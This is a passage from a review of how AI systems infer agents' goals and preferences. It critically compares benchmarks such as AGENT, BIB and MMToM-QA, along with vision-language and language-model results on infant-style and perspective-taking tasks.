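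The small training set may be part of the reason. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, repeat Julian Jara-Ettinger's observation that the original ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a 6-month-old. Shu and colleagues trained ToMnet-G on 1,920 trials, and on fewer when they left some out. Training the network on ten or a hundred times as many trials of the same types would show whether it needs more data or more variety. More examples of the same four efficiency types would not remove the misleading regularity.

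### What BIPaCK's advantage is worth

Reduced training hardly affects BIPaCK because its main concepts are built in rather than learned from the training trials. Solidity and effort, for example, are part of its physics engine, so they remain whichever trials are left out. Its held-out scores therefore show that a few general assumptions about agents and physics cover all four scenarios, not that it generalizes better than the neural network from the same evidence. Like the planner on BIB, BIPaCK also matches the answer key better than the people it is compared with.

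Like the SIMPLE model of social scenes, BIPaCK benefits from using a simulator to interpret scenes that a simulator produced. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that BIPaCK needs an accurate 3D reconstruction of the scene and a built-in model of its physics, which may not be available for real scenes. TechTalks' *Can AI learn to reason about the world like children?* (2021) makes the same point about the dataset's labels, which a robot in a cluttered kitchen would not have.

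A machine might be able to learn the physics from video instead. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) measured the "surprise", or prediction error, of V-JEPA, a network that predicts an abstract summary of the next part of a video rather than its pixels. V-JEPA could tell physically plausible videos from implausible ones without training on any data from the tests. *IntPhys 2* (2025) describes a scene where V-JEPA failed. A ball goes behind a screen and should reappear, but the network's prediction error was no higher when it didn't, apparently because the task required information from almost 200 frames earlier.

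BIPaCK infers what an agent wants partly from the effort its rejected options would have taken, so it has to calculate the effort of a jump the agent never makes. A learned model that could only notice impossible events would not be enough.

### AGENT and BIB compared

Both benchmarks test object goals and efficient paths. BIB adds several agents, blocked goals, tools and agents that move inefficiently. AGENT adds hidden obstacles and cost-reward trade-offs, and its physical obstacles are more varied. AGENT compares models with adults, who can rate every video, while BIB compares them with infants, whose responses were inconclusive on most of its tasks. The adult ratings make AGENT's answer key more reliable, but they provide less evidence about which expectations come early in life.

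Gandhi and colleagues object that AGENT tests generalization with many different training splits, most of which involve only minor differences between training and test. They argue that BIB has a single, more demanding split, and note in support that behavioural cloning does worse on BIB than on AGENT. Bortoletto and colleagues repeat the criticism of the splits, and tested IRENE only on BIB, which they considered more accessible.

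The criticism is fair for the score with full training, where ToMnet-G had already seen every kind of trial in the test. It is less convincing for the held-out scores, because ToMnet-G's score fell to 5% with a solid obstacle in the way, which may look like a minor change. The comparison of behavioural cloning also involves different networks with different inputs. On the trials most like BIB's toy swap, those with two equally accessible objects, ToMnet-G was not far above chance even after full training, so the benchmarks agree more on this central question than their overall scores suggest.

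Shu and colleagues do not appear to have replied directly. In their paper, they treat the two benchmarks as partly overlapping and stress AGENT's additional concepts and richer physics. The first version of BIB's paper also calls the benchmarks "largely complementary", and Gandhi and colleagues hoped researchers would test new models on both.

That hasn't happened, as far as published results show. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) reviews models of infant-like reasoning about agents, but the transformers and Bayesian models it lists were tested on BIB. *AutoToM* (2025) presents an inverse planner that is a natural successor to BIPaCK because it constructs its own model of the agent. It reports scores on five other benchmarks, but not on AGENT. AGENT's held-out tests would also be difficult to repeat with today's large pretrained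 models, because nobody can clear their training data of every example of a person taking the easier route.

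## Vision-language models judging pictures and animations

The neural networks in the BIB and AGENT studies learned from animations made to train them. Vision-language models learn from very large collections of pictures and text, and they answer questions about images or videos in words. Researchers can therefore test them much as they test adults, by showing them a scene and asking about it. One such model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made judgements of animated shapes that agreed poorly with those of adults.

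### Terrain costs and package rewards

*Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on the astronaut task, which involves rating terrain costs and package rewards. Two were large commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4V (November 2023) and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (February 2024). The other three (Fuyu, Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2) were open models with seven or eight billion parameters. All five date from 2023 or early 2024 and are now several generations old.

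The models saw 47 still pictures. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues compared each model's ratings with the average ratings of 90 people, using a regression in which a coefficient of 0 means no relation. The coefficients ranged from −0.24 to 0.16 for terrain costs and from −0.02 to 0.39 for package rewards.

The 0.39 was for Claude 3, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.66. The relation was therefore probably real, but no model's reward ratings accounted for more than 11% of the variation. Fuyu and LLaMA-Adapter V2 are excluded from parts of the comparison because they gave the same rating every time.

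The second psychology task came from a 2023 study by Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg. A red agent has ten steps to reach a star on a grid, and a blue agent pushes or pulls boxes to help or hinder it. The models saw 24 pictures and rated the blue agent's intention from "definitely hinder" to "definitely help". Individual people's ratings agreed with the human average with a coefficient of 0.93, while the best model, Otter, reached 0.19 and Claude 3 scored −0.25.

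Claude 3's negative score is based on only 24 pictures. By a rough calculation, a relation that weak would arise by chance about one time in five, so the score does not show that the model mistook helping for hindering. The models did no better when asked whether the red agent would have reached the star alone. GPT-4V and Claude 3 had coefficients of 0.15 and 0.17, compared with 0.83 for people.

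### Failing to see or failing to infer

A model can misjudge a package because it can't infer preferences or because it can't make out the picture. To help tell these apart, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues first asked the models easier questions. The models had some trouble naming the background colour of the astronaut pictures, perhaps because it wasn't uniform, and most models other than GPT-4V struggled to count the packages. In the help-or-hinder pictures, GPT-4V and Claude 3 always named the white background correctly but often miscounted the boxes, although there were never more than three.

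If a model fails these checks, for example because it can't count the packages, its poor ratings may reflect a failure to see the picture, and they are little evidence about whether it can infer what the astronaut wants. Passing the checks doesn't show that a model has seen everything it needs to give the right ratings. GPT-4V could count the packages, but the right ratings depend on the astronaut's route, which neither check covered.

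Another task in the same study suggests that the models may have had trouble reading routes. It showed two balls with arrows marking their paths, and most models had trouble saying whether the balls moved left or right, even though the prompt explained the arrows. GPT-4V's weak ratings of the astronaut could therefore come from misreading the route or from failing to infer the rewards. A better check would also ask which terrains the astronaut crossed and which packages it collected. A model that answered both correctly but still misjudged the rewards would have failed at the inference.

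In *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025) asked four models open-ended questions about 30 images and found that smaller models sometimes showed the opposite mismatch, naming the right intention while relying on the wrong visual cues. *BabyVision* (2026), a test of early visual abilities, cites a finding that models could score 42.9% on a college-level benchmark with the images removed. A correct answer about an agent's goal is therefore better evidence that the model used the picture if the model answers incorrectly without it.

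### Two triangles in silence

Researchers have tested newer models on the Frith-Happé animations, which psychologists have used with people since 2000. Each silent clip shows two triangles moving for about twenty seconds. In some clips the triangles drift at random, and in others one chases or follows the other. In the rest, one triangle seems to coax, mock or trick the other, and most adults describe these clips in terms of what the triangles think and feel.

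In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed nine leading models twelve of these clips, four of each kind. The models received each clip as one still image, a grid of sixteen frames numbered in order, and described what happened. The prompt didn't identify the kind of clip or use any words about mental states.

Three other language models then scored the descriptions, using a scale developed for human answers. Intentionality, from 0 to 5, measures how much a description credits the triangles with purposes and thoughts. Appropriateness, from 0 to 3, measures how well it fits the scripted story. Zhang and colleagues gave the judges the script but not the name of the model that wrote each description. The judges scored 14 published examples accurately, but the researchers did not have people rate the nine models' descriptions.

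On the coaxing and mocking clips, the nine models averaged 2.31 for intentionality and 0.94 for appropriateness. Every model scored below the averages for adults without autism in an earlier study, which were 4.3 and 1.7. On the clips where one triangle chases or follows the other, seven of the nine models scored closer to adults without autism than to autistic adults, the study's other comparison group.

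Chasing and following are closer than mocking to what the infant tests measure, but a control experiment makes it doubtful that these scores show the models recognising simple goals. When four of the models were given only a single frame from the middle of each chasing clip, their average intentionality score was 1.98, against 1.96 with all sixteen frames. Without movement, their descriptions were less appropriate but attributed as much purpose to the triangles.

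Motion made more difference to the other clips. Showing all the frames instead of one raised intentionality from 1.96 to 2.65 for coaxing and mocking, and lowered it from 1.48 to 0.98 for random drifting. Reversing the frame order changed very little. This may mean that the models ignored the order, although a chase played backwards still looks like a chase, with the roles exchanged. The toy swap would be a stricter test, because moving to the ball means something quite different from moving away from it.

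Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models See What You Want But Not What You See*, reported better results on intentions. In more than 300 experiments based on real-world scenarios and classic psychological tasks, models did well at understanding intentions but worse at working out how a scene looks from somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues argue that everyday scenes contain faces, dialogue and familiar settings, which may lead a model to the answer without any inference about minds. That could explain the difference, but so could the unusual format of the triangle task, since a grid of stills conveys motion poorly compared with a film.

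### The block the director cannot see

The second test in Zhang and colleagues' study concerns perspective rather than goals, but it separates seeing from inferring much better than colour and counting questions do. Three coloured blocks stand on a table, and a partition hides one of them from a "director" on the far side. The director asks for the largest block to be moved. If the partition hides the largest block, the director must mean the larger of the other two.

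The models answered three prompts about each of twelve scenes. The first required them to state which blocks the director could see, the second to choose which block to move, and the third to do both in that order. The table gives the number of correct answers out of twelve, along with each model's scores on the coaxing and mocking clips.

| Model | What the director sees | Block to move | Block to move, after stating the view | Intentionality (0–5) | Appropriateness (0–3) |
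|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 2.67 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 1.25 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 | 2.92 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 | 3.08 | 1.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.17 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 3.00 | 1.33 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 | 2.92 | 1.17 |

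Apart from Gemini 3.0 Pro, the models chose the right block in one of 96 scenes. In 78% of all scenes, the panel picked the block that only the model could see. Children and adults also make this mistake, adults less often.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the partition, so that the largest block in view was the right answer, all seven models they retested scored 12 out of 12. These models could find the blocks, compare their sizes and follow the instruction, so poor vision doesn't explain the failure with the partition in place. Most were also right fairly often about what the director saw, but they failed to use that information when choosing a block.

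Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves several models' performance, since Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 0 to 12 and two others from 0 to 10 when they had to state the director's view first. GPT-5.4 did not improve. But besides making the models reason, the combined prompt hints that the director's view matters. Asking the models to think step by step, without mentioning the director's view, would separate the two effects.

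### Distances to groups of people

Zhang and colleagues also measured how close each model's scores were to the averages of typical adults and of autistic adults. On the coaxing and mocking clips, all nine models were closer to the autistic adults. The distance from the models' average to that group was 0.73, compared with 2.13 to typical adults.

They describe the distances as geometry and warn against reading them as a diagnosis. The warning is justified because the autistic group averaged lower than typical adults on both scales, with 2.9 for intentionality and 0.5 for appropriateness, so almost any model that does badly will be nearer to that group. A model that scored zero on everything would be 2.9 points from the autistic average and 4.6 from the typical one. The comparison therefore shows that the models scored low, but not that they interpret the triangles as autistic people do.

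The finding that no model was closest to typical adults on both tasks also needs care, because all nine were closer to the autistic group on the triangles, so no result on the director task could have changed it. Zhang and colleagues compared groups on the director task by the gap between stating what the director sees and choosing the right block. The gap was about 0.44 for typical adults and 0.34 for autistic adults.

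By this measure, GPT-5.4 is nearer to typical adults, with a gap of 0.83, although it never chose the right block. Gemini 3.0 Pro answered everything correctly, so it has no gap and comes out nearer to the autistic group. Zhang and colleagues call that result an artefact. When they added children and adolescents to the comparison, six of the nine models were closest to one of the younger groups. The scores in the table are more informative than the labels, and they support the broader claim that success on one task doesn't guarantee success on the other. Gemini 3.5 Flash came closest to typical adults on the triangles but never chose the right block until it had stated the director's view.

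### A verbal answer is not a surprise score

On BIB, a network's prediction error provides a surprise score without anyone asking it a question. A vision-language model usually has to answer a question, and the wording can supply part of the answer. Asking "Which toy does the agent want?" implies that the agent wants a toy, which is the assumption the toy swap tests for. Asking "Where will the agent go next?" is more neutral.

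A one-word answer also does not show how strongly the model favours it. A model that gives the ball a probability of 0.51 in one case and 0.99 in another, with the rest going to the bear, may answer "the ball" both times. If surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, a trip to the bear would score 0.71 in the first case and 4.61 in the second. Researchers can calculate such scores when they have access to the probabilities a vision-language model assigns to possible answers.

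Another option is to show the model each outcome and ask how surprising it is, as Shu and colleagues did with adults on AGENT. That would allow a direct comparison by paired accuracy. But a model may have learned from text what people find surprising, so it could give a sensible rating even if its own predictions of the agent's path were quite different. The director task shows the reverse problem, in which a model gives the right information in one answer but fails to use it in the next. A single verbal answer can therefore make a model look better or worse than its other answers would.

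*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) tests video-prediction models on physical events. It points out that surprise scores can also mislead, because error summed over a whole scene may come from something other than the impossible event, so it measures error only in the parts of the video where the violation is visible. The same method could help in tests with agents, since the two outcomes of a toy swap differ in the agent's path as well as the toy it reaches.

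### Prompts, frames and familiar clips

Small changes to a test can produce large changes in a model's answers. On the astronaut task, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues found that changing a few characters of the prompt could affect the ratings. They also limited GPT-4V to a single token, the short unit of text a language model produces at each step, so it could not write out its reasoning about the route before giving a number. In the director task, GPT-5.4 correctly stated what the director could see in 10 of 12 scenes when that was the only question, but in only 3 when it was the first half of the combined prompt.

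Results also depend on whether a model chooses a goal from a list or has to state one itself. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes a benchmark in which models infer a person's goal from video, sound and other data recorded by a wearable device. The best model chose the right goal from a list 84% of the time, compared with 93% for people. When models had to state a goal themselves, they produced a relevant one only 55% of the time. The 84% and 55% figures measure different things, but they show that a model that can recognise a plausible goal can't always produce one.

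Gemini's poor agreement with adults in Ying and colleagues' study may also be partly due to the answer format. Each adult picked one goal for an agent, while Gemini had to spread its probability over exactly ten. The prompt's example used nearly equal values, such as 0.12 and 0.11. If every adult chose the same goal and Gemini gave it 0.12, dividing the rest equally among nine others, the correlation would be only about 0.35, even though Gemini's first choice would be right every time. There is no evidence that Gemini's answers were this flat, and the format can't explain its low accuracy when two agents competed for an object, because accuracy counted only the first choice. Still, the format is a reason to trust the accuracy scores more than the correlations.

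For videos, researchers must also decide which frames a model sees. Zhang and colleagues tried several formats on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can take video directly, and measured how closely the scores matched those for the full video. The match was 85.8% for sixteen small frames in one grid, 41.0% for sixty-four frames of the same size in one grid, and 88.2% for sixty-four separate images. The comparison used only three clips, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was not one of the nine models in the panel, so the format that works best for it may not be the best for them.

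Numbering the frames helped five of the nine models rank the clips by intentionality, with coaxing highest, chasing next and random lowest. No model produced this ranking without the numbers. The average scores hardly changed, however, so trouble following the order of the frames explains only part of the shortfall.

A model could score higher on a published test if it is already familiar with it. The Frith-Happé animations have been in the psychological literature for 25 years, and a model that recognised them might repeat what people usually say about them. This can't explain the low scores that Zhang and colleagues found, but it would be a concern if a later model did well. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that their models had memorised the answers, because the human ratings are stored in separate files from the pictures. That doesn't rule out the models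 having learned how people generally respond to such tasks.

### No published BIB score for current models

A search of preprints in October 2026 found no BIB or AGENT score for a current vision-language model, though one may have appeared elsewhere. The lack of a score is not evidence that these models would fail. The astronaut results are too old to predict how current models would do, and the triangle clips do not test object goals or efficient paths.

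Sixteen frames spread evenly over the nine trips of a BIB episode would leave fewer than two per trip. That might be enough to show which toy the agent reached, but not whether it took a detour. A model could then fail the efficiency tasks simply because the frames missed the relevant part of the path.

Familiarity is easier to deal with because BIB's program can generate new scenes. A fair test would use these scenes and several wordings of the question. It would first check that the model could say which toy the agent reached on each trip and what path it took. If the model passed those checks but still expected the agent to return to the old place after the toys swapped positions, the error would lie in how it generalised from the trips rather than in how well it perceived them.

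## Language models inferring goals and preferences from text

A written description can state which toy an agent reached, so a model that then misjudges the goal hasn't simply misread an image. But a description can also give away the goal. In a story from the benchmark *CoMMET* (2026), a boy called Leo sees a cool blue robot and changes his mind, and one of the questions is which toy Leo wants. Most of the tests in this section require more inference, because the model has to work out what someone wants from what they did. *CoMMET* points out that most benchmarks of this kind concentrate on beliefs, so such tests are still in the minority.

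### Gambles, candies and electric shocks

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) tested how language models reason about people's choices in two tasks. In the forward task, a model reads the options and predicts what people will choose. In the backward task, it reads what someone chose and infers what that person likes. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3, all now several generations old.

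The forward task used 9,831 choices between two gambles, and at least 15 people had faced each choice. For example, one gamble might pay $5 for certain and the other might give a 50% chance of $12. The second has an expected value of $6, so someone who always maximizes expected value will take it, but many people would rather have the certain $5.

When the models reasoned step by step, the strongest ones predicted the gamble with the higher expected value nearly every time. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with expected value at 0.94, while people's actual choices correlated with it at only 0.48. The reported errors imply that GPT-4o predicted the higher-value gamble in about 97% of problems and that people chose it in about 74%. (GPT-4o's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.61. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.48, because the researchers apparently used the share of people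 choosing each gamble for one and a simple yes or no for the other.)

Part of this gap is harmless. If 60% of people take a gamble, the best guess about any one person is that she takes it, and a model that always makes this guess will look more consistent than people are. Predicting the proportion of people who choose each gamble is a better test, and it showed the same pattern, with slightly lower correlations with expected value.

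The preference for expected value depended on the written reasoning. When GPT-4o answered immediately, the correlation between its answers and expected value fell to 0.28. GPT-4-Turbo's immediate answers seemed to take probabilities into account only some of the time. Perhaps the models don't reliably assume that people are rational, and expected value is just the easiest thing to calculate when they write about a gamble. Oddly, GPT-4o's predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to human choices than its predictions for humans were.

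The backward task comes from a 2017 experiment by Jern and colleagues. Participants saw 47 choices in which someone took a candy called X, alone or with other candies, and ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X. Suppose X is worth either 1 or 4 to her, with equal probability, and candies A and B are worth 2 each. If she follows the Boltzmann-rational choice rule with β = 1, taking X instead of A raises the probability that X is worth 4 from 0.50 to 0.77. Taking X instead of A and B together raises it to 0.91.

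The order reverses when the options are electric shocks instead of candies, because nearly anyone would take one shock over two. If the same values are made negative, the probability that X is the milder kind of shock is 0.86 after she chooses it over A, but only 0.66 after she chooses it over A and B together.

GPT-4-Turbo could not rank 47 choices at once, so all the models compared them two at a time, reasoning step by step. The researchers then ranked the choices by how many comparisons each one won. The table shows how well these rankings agreed with people's rankings and with those of a rational theory, which ranks choices by how much X should be worth to the chooser on average, given what she chose.

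| Model | People, candies | Theory, candies | People, shocks | Theory, shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| People | – | 0.98 | – | 0.90 |

GPT-4o ranked the candy choices almost exactly as people did, though its correlation with them fell to 0.65 without step-by-step reasoning. Every model matched people more closely than it matched the theory, most clearly on shocks. Liu, Geng and colleagues suggest that models and people may share some shortcuts. They accept that the models may have been trained on data from the 2017 experiment, but argue that shuffled items and pairwise questions would keep a model from reciting it. Although these measures deal with memorised answers, the models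 could still have learned from ordinary text what people conclude from one another's choices.

A ranking also can't show how rational a model assumes people are. If β is 0.1 in the candy example, the two probabilities are 0.536 and 0.540, so either choice reveals almost nothing, but the order is the same as before. A model could therefore rank choices as people do and still infer far too much from a single choice.

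Newer models may behave differently on the gambles. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like responses in economic tasks about preferences. But they tested the models' own choices, and a model that chooses like a person won't necessarily predict people well.

### Searching a kitchen

People usually reveal their goals through a series of actions rather than a single choice between candies. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark in which a simulated person searches an apartment, and each question offers two statements about the person's goal or belief. For example, James opens a fridge with apples in it, closes it and walks towards a cabinet that contains wine, so he is more likely to want wine than an apple. The text version lists what is in each container and what the person does.

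Of the 600 questions, 300 are about goals. The table shows the percentage of these answered correctly; guessing would score 50%. The "hybrid" is the researchers' own system, here using the language model LLaMA 2. The last row uses GPT-4V instead of GPT-4.

| What the person does | People | GPT-4 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for a container that holds one of the two objects, having passed up the other | 85.8 | 48.0 | 54.7 |
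| Heads for a container but, according to the question, doesn't think one of the objects is in it | 76.7 | 42.7 | 66.7 |
| Opens a container and closes it without taking anything | 65.0 | 2.7 | 50.7 |
| Moves in the general direction of an object that is still far away | 68.3 | 42.7 | 62.7 |
| All goal questions, text only | 74.0 | 34.0 | 58.7 |
| All goal questions, text and video | 88.5 | 34.7 | 73.3 |

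GPT-4's 2.7% means two right answers out of 75. Like BC-MLP's low score on BIB, this does not look like guessing. When someone looked into a container and left everything there, GPT-4 nearly always chose the wrong goal. Jin and colleagues suspect that it treated the contents of the container the person had just opened as the only possible goals. BIB's video transformer may similarly have linked an agent with the last thing it touched. That rule works in the toy swap, but it fails here because the person has just shown no interest in anything in the last container.

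SymbolicToM, a method that strips irrelevant text from the prompt, raised GPT-4's scores on the first two kinds of question to 73.3% and 66.7%. It scored zero on the third kind.

People also did worse with text alone, probably because the text leaves out details such as which way the person is facing. With video alone they scored 64.6%, since a camera can't show what is inside closed cupboards. *MuMA-ToM* (2024), a later benchmark with several agents, criticises the earlier one because its text and video each cover the whole activity, which makes it hard to tell what a model learned from each. The human scores suggest that the text and video overlap only partly.

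### A language model inside an inverse planner

The hybrid, BIP-ALM (Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models), uses a language model for only part of the inference.

1. A vision program turns the video frames into a map of the objects and their relations. GPT-4 turns the text into short statements such as "In(apple, fridge)" and a list of actions.
2. The system merges the two into one record, with a time step for each action.
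3. It turns the two possible answers into hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a belief about where the goal object is.
4. It works out what the person could have seen at every step, and so where she might still expect to find the object.
5. It gives a language model the scene, the goal and the belief, and reads off how probable the model finds the action that the person actually took.
6. It multiplies these probabilities over all the steps, allows for how plausible the belief is, and chooses the hypothesis with the higher total.

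Suppose someone walks to the fridge, sees the apples inside and closes the door without taking one. If the probability of walking to the fridge is 0.3 whether she wants an apple or wine, that step favours neither goal. If the probability of closing the door empty-handed is 0.05 for someone who wants an apple and 0.8 for someone who wants wine, her actions favour wine by 16 to 1. The language model only estimates how likely each action is given a goal, and Bayes' rule uses those estimates to infer the goal.

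Two small language models did better inside the planner than GPT-4 did by itself. On the text-only goal questions, GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, scored 52.3% by itself and 61.7% as part of the hybrid. The hybrid's language model was also fine-tuned on 1,000 simulated videos with labelled goals and beliefs. But Jin and colleagues report that the planner still beat GPT-4 overall without fine-tuning its small language models, and that a video model they trained on the same material stayed at chance overall. The structure of the inference therefore seems to matter more than the additional data.

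Like BIPaCK and SIMPLE, the hybrid interprets simulated people who behave much as its planner assumes. Jin and colleagues partly address this with 120 questions about characters that real people controlled in apartments new to the system, and they report that their method generalised. The hybrid's weakest result is on the question that GPT-4 failed, in which someone closes a container without taking anything. From text alone, the LLaMA 2 version was at chance on this question and the GPT-J version scored 30.7%.

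The designers of BIP-ALM decided in advance which mental states it should consider. *AutoToM* leaves that choice to the program, with GPT-4o proposing the possibilities and estimating the probabilities. It begins with the last action and as few mental states as possible. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds a goal or a belief, or goes back another step. It rates each candidate model of the person by

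U = −H − 0.02 × n

where H is the entropy of the answer and n is the number of hidden mental variables. The program stops once U reaches −0.693, which is the value for a 50:50 answer with no variables at all. With three variables, an answer of 60 to 40 has a U of −0.73, so the search continues. At 70 to 30 it is −0.67, and the program answers.

In the first version of the paper, GPT-4o alone got 32.3% of MMToM-QA's goal questions right, and *AutoToM* using GPT-4o got 62.3%. On MuMA-ToM's questions about social goals, the scores were 57.0% and 77.0%. According to the version published later in 2025, *AutoToM* also outperforms large reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

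The formula favors models that produce high-confidence inferences, though, and a model of the person that wrongly leaves out a belief can still produce them. Across all of MMToM-QA, a variant that always considered both beliefs and goals scored 79.8%, against 75.5% for the full program. On MuMA-ToM, the same variant scored 50.8%, against 81.4% for the full program. Letting the program choose the model helps across many kinds of problem, but a fixed model can do better on the kind it fits.

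### Plans with missing steps

Computer scientists have long studied a similar problem called goal recognition, in which a program is given some of an agent's actions and picks the agent's goal from a list. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four language models such problems, in settings that included stacking blocks and delivering packages by truck. Each model received the rules, the starting position, the possible goals and an ordered but often incomplete list of actions, all in a formal planning language. It then named the goal it rated most likely, or several if they tied.

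For comparison, the researchers used an older method based on landmarks, which are actions an agent must take to reach a goal. The method scores each goal by the fraction of its landmarks that appear in the record. If the record contains three of the four landmarks for one goal and two of the five for another, the scores are 0.75 and 0.40, and the method picks the first goal.

An answer counts as correct if the true goal is among those named. The table gives the percentage correct over all four settings.

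| Share of actions shown | Landmark method | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 44.3 |
| 30% | 59.4 | 68.5 | 37.1 | 31.9 |
| 50% | 69.0 | 76.7 | 45.5 | 36.4 |
| 70% | 87.4 | 85.6 | 55.0 | 37.5 |
| 100% | 98.8 | 96.9 | 78.5 | 44.8 |

GPT-OSS, a small open model from OpenAI, did better than GPT-5.4, the company's leading model at the time of the tests. At 10%, GPT-OSS's lead over the landmark method is less impressive than it looks, because it named an average of 4.9 goals per problem, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method.

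Gusmão and colleagues go too far in concluding that GPT-4o stays with its prior expectations however much evidence it receives. In the block-stacking problems, which have about 20 possible goals, GPT-4o named 5.3 goals on average when it saw a tenth of the actions and 2.0 when it saw them all. Its accuracy hardly changed (43.5% and 41.3%) even though it made far fewer guesses, which means that it did learn something from the extra actions.

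The fourth model, the small Qwen 3.5-9B, got only 24.5% right even when it saw every action. But it named an average of 0.3 goals per problem, so it usually gave no usable answer. On delivery problems that showed 70% of the actions, where it named about one goal each time, it was right 81% of the time. Its low overall score is therefore poor evidence that it can't infer goals.

When a model sees the whole plan, it hardly needs to reason about the agent's intentions, because it can follow the actions to the end and check which of the listed goals has been achieved. GPT-4o's score of 44.8% with whole plans is mainly due to a failure to keep track of blocks and trucks. The incomplete records test goal attribution better, and on those GPT-5.4 was right about half the time or less.

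### Fifty metres to the car wash

In these tests, the model has to work out what someone wants. In one that spread online in early 2026, the model is told the goal and has to choose an efficient way to reach it. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and the model has to say whether they should walk or drive. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich made each model choose one and explain its choice. Only 11 of the 53 chose the correct answer, to drive, and about a third of a human comparison group also got it wrong.

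IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a model that recommended walking because starting the car and finding a spot would take longer. This advice would be sensible for almost any other errand over such a short distance. The model minimized the time the trip would take but didn't account for its purpose, which was to wash the car. Similarly, ToMnet-G favored a direct path through a solid obstacle on AGENT.

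A single question is weak evidence, and Wunderlich's company sells access to language models, so the post is also advertising. The question is now so widely known that a later model could pass because it had read about it. A better test would use many errands, some that require taking the car and some that don't. A brief search in October 2026 found no such test of current models and no text version of the infant tasks with barriers and ramps, though either may exist.

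### What the wording gives away

If the toy swap is put into words, the wording can determine what a model predicts. The writer has to choose between "the agent goes to the ball" and "the agent goes to the left". After eight sentences of either kind, a model that merely continues the pattern will predict another trip to the ball or to the left accordingly, so the writer has already made the assumption that the infant test is meant to detect.

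Identifying the agent and the objects for a model helps it less. IRENE received a list of everything on BIB's grid, with the agent labelled, and still scored at chance on object goals. A fair text version could give the model the same kind of list, with the agent's position at each moment and the positions of both toys, and require it to infer that the agent always ends up where the ball is.

Familiar words help too. Gusmão and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models planned much worse when researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects. Their test kept the usual names, so a model could draw on what it had read about trucks and packages. Repeating the test with invented names would show how much of the 78.5% or 96.9% depends on familiar ones.

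Language models have also been trained on countless explanations of why people do things, whereas an 11-month-old understands few words. A model that passes a text test may therefore have learned goal attribution from those explanations, which infants can't have done to the same extent. Yet despite this training, GPT-4 did not infer that someone who closes a cupboard empty-handed probably wants something else, perhaps because people seldom write down anything so obvious. For the gambles, Liu, Geng and colleagues raise the related possibility that editors remove mistakes and bad reasoning from published text, so models learn an inaccurate picture of how people behave.

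## Built-in assumptions or learning from data

Inverse planners, whose programmers supplied a model of goal-seeking agents, pass nearly every infant-style test. Neural networks, which have to learn how agents behave, pass some and fail others. These results don't show that a machine needs built-in assumptions about agents to attribute goals as people do, because the planners also had cleaner input than most of the networks, and the infants had months of experience that no network had. A few recent models also seem to have learned the preference for objects over places from general training.

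### A toy swap for general-purpose models

*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, by Shify Treger and Shimon Ullman, describes a goal attribution test given to eight vision-language models and 200 adults. In 100 videos, an animate actor such as a girl or a dog went to one of two objects. In another 100, a pendulum pushed an inanimate actor such as a ball, which stopped near one of the objects. The objects then changed places, and each model or adult chose between two pictures of what would happen next. The correct picture showed an animate actor going to the same object in its new place, or an inanimate actor returning to the same place as before.

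The table shows how often observers chose the old place, calculated from the published accuracies. An observer that distinguishes the two kinds of actor should have a large positive difference.

| Observer | Old place, animate actor (%) | Old place, inanimate actor (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 25 | 81 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 15 | 88 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 | 90 | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 58 | 42 |
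| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63 | 94 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 52 | 49 | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 60 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 59 | 47 | −12 |

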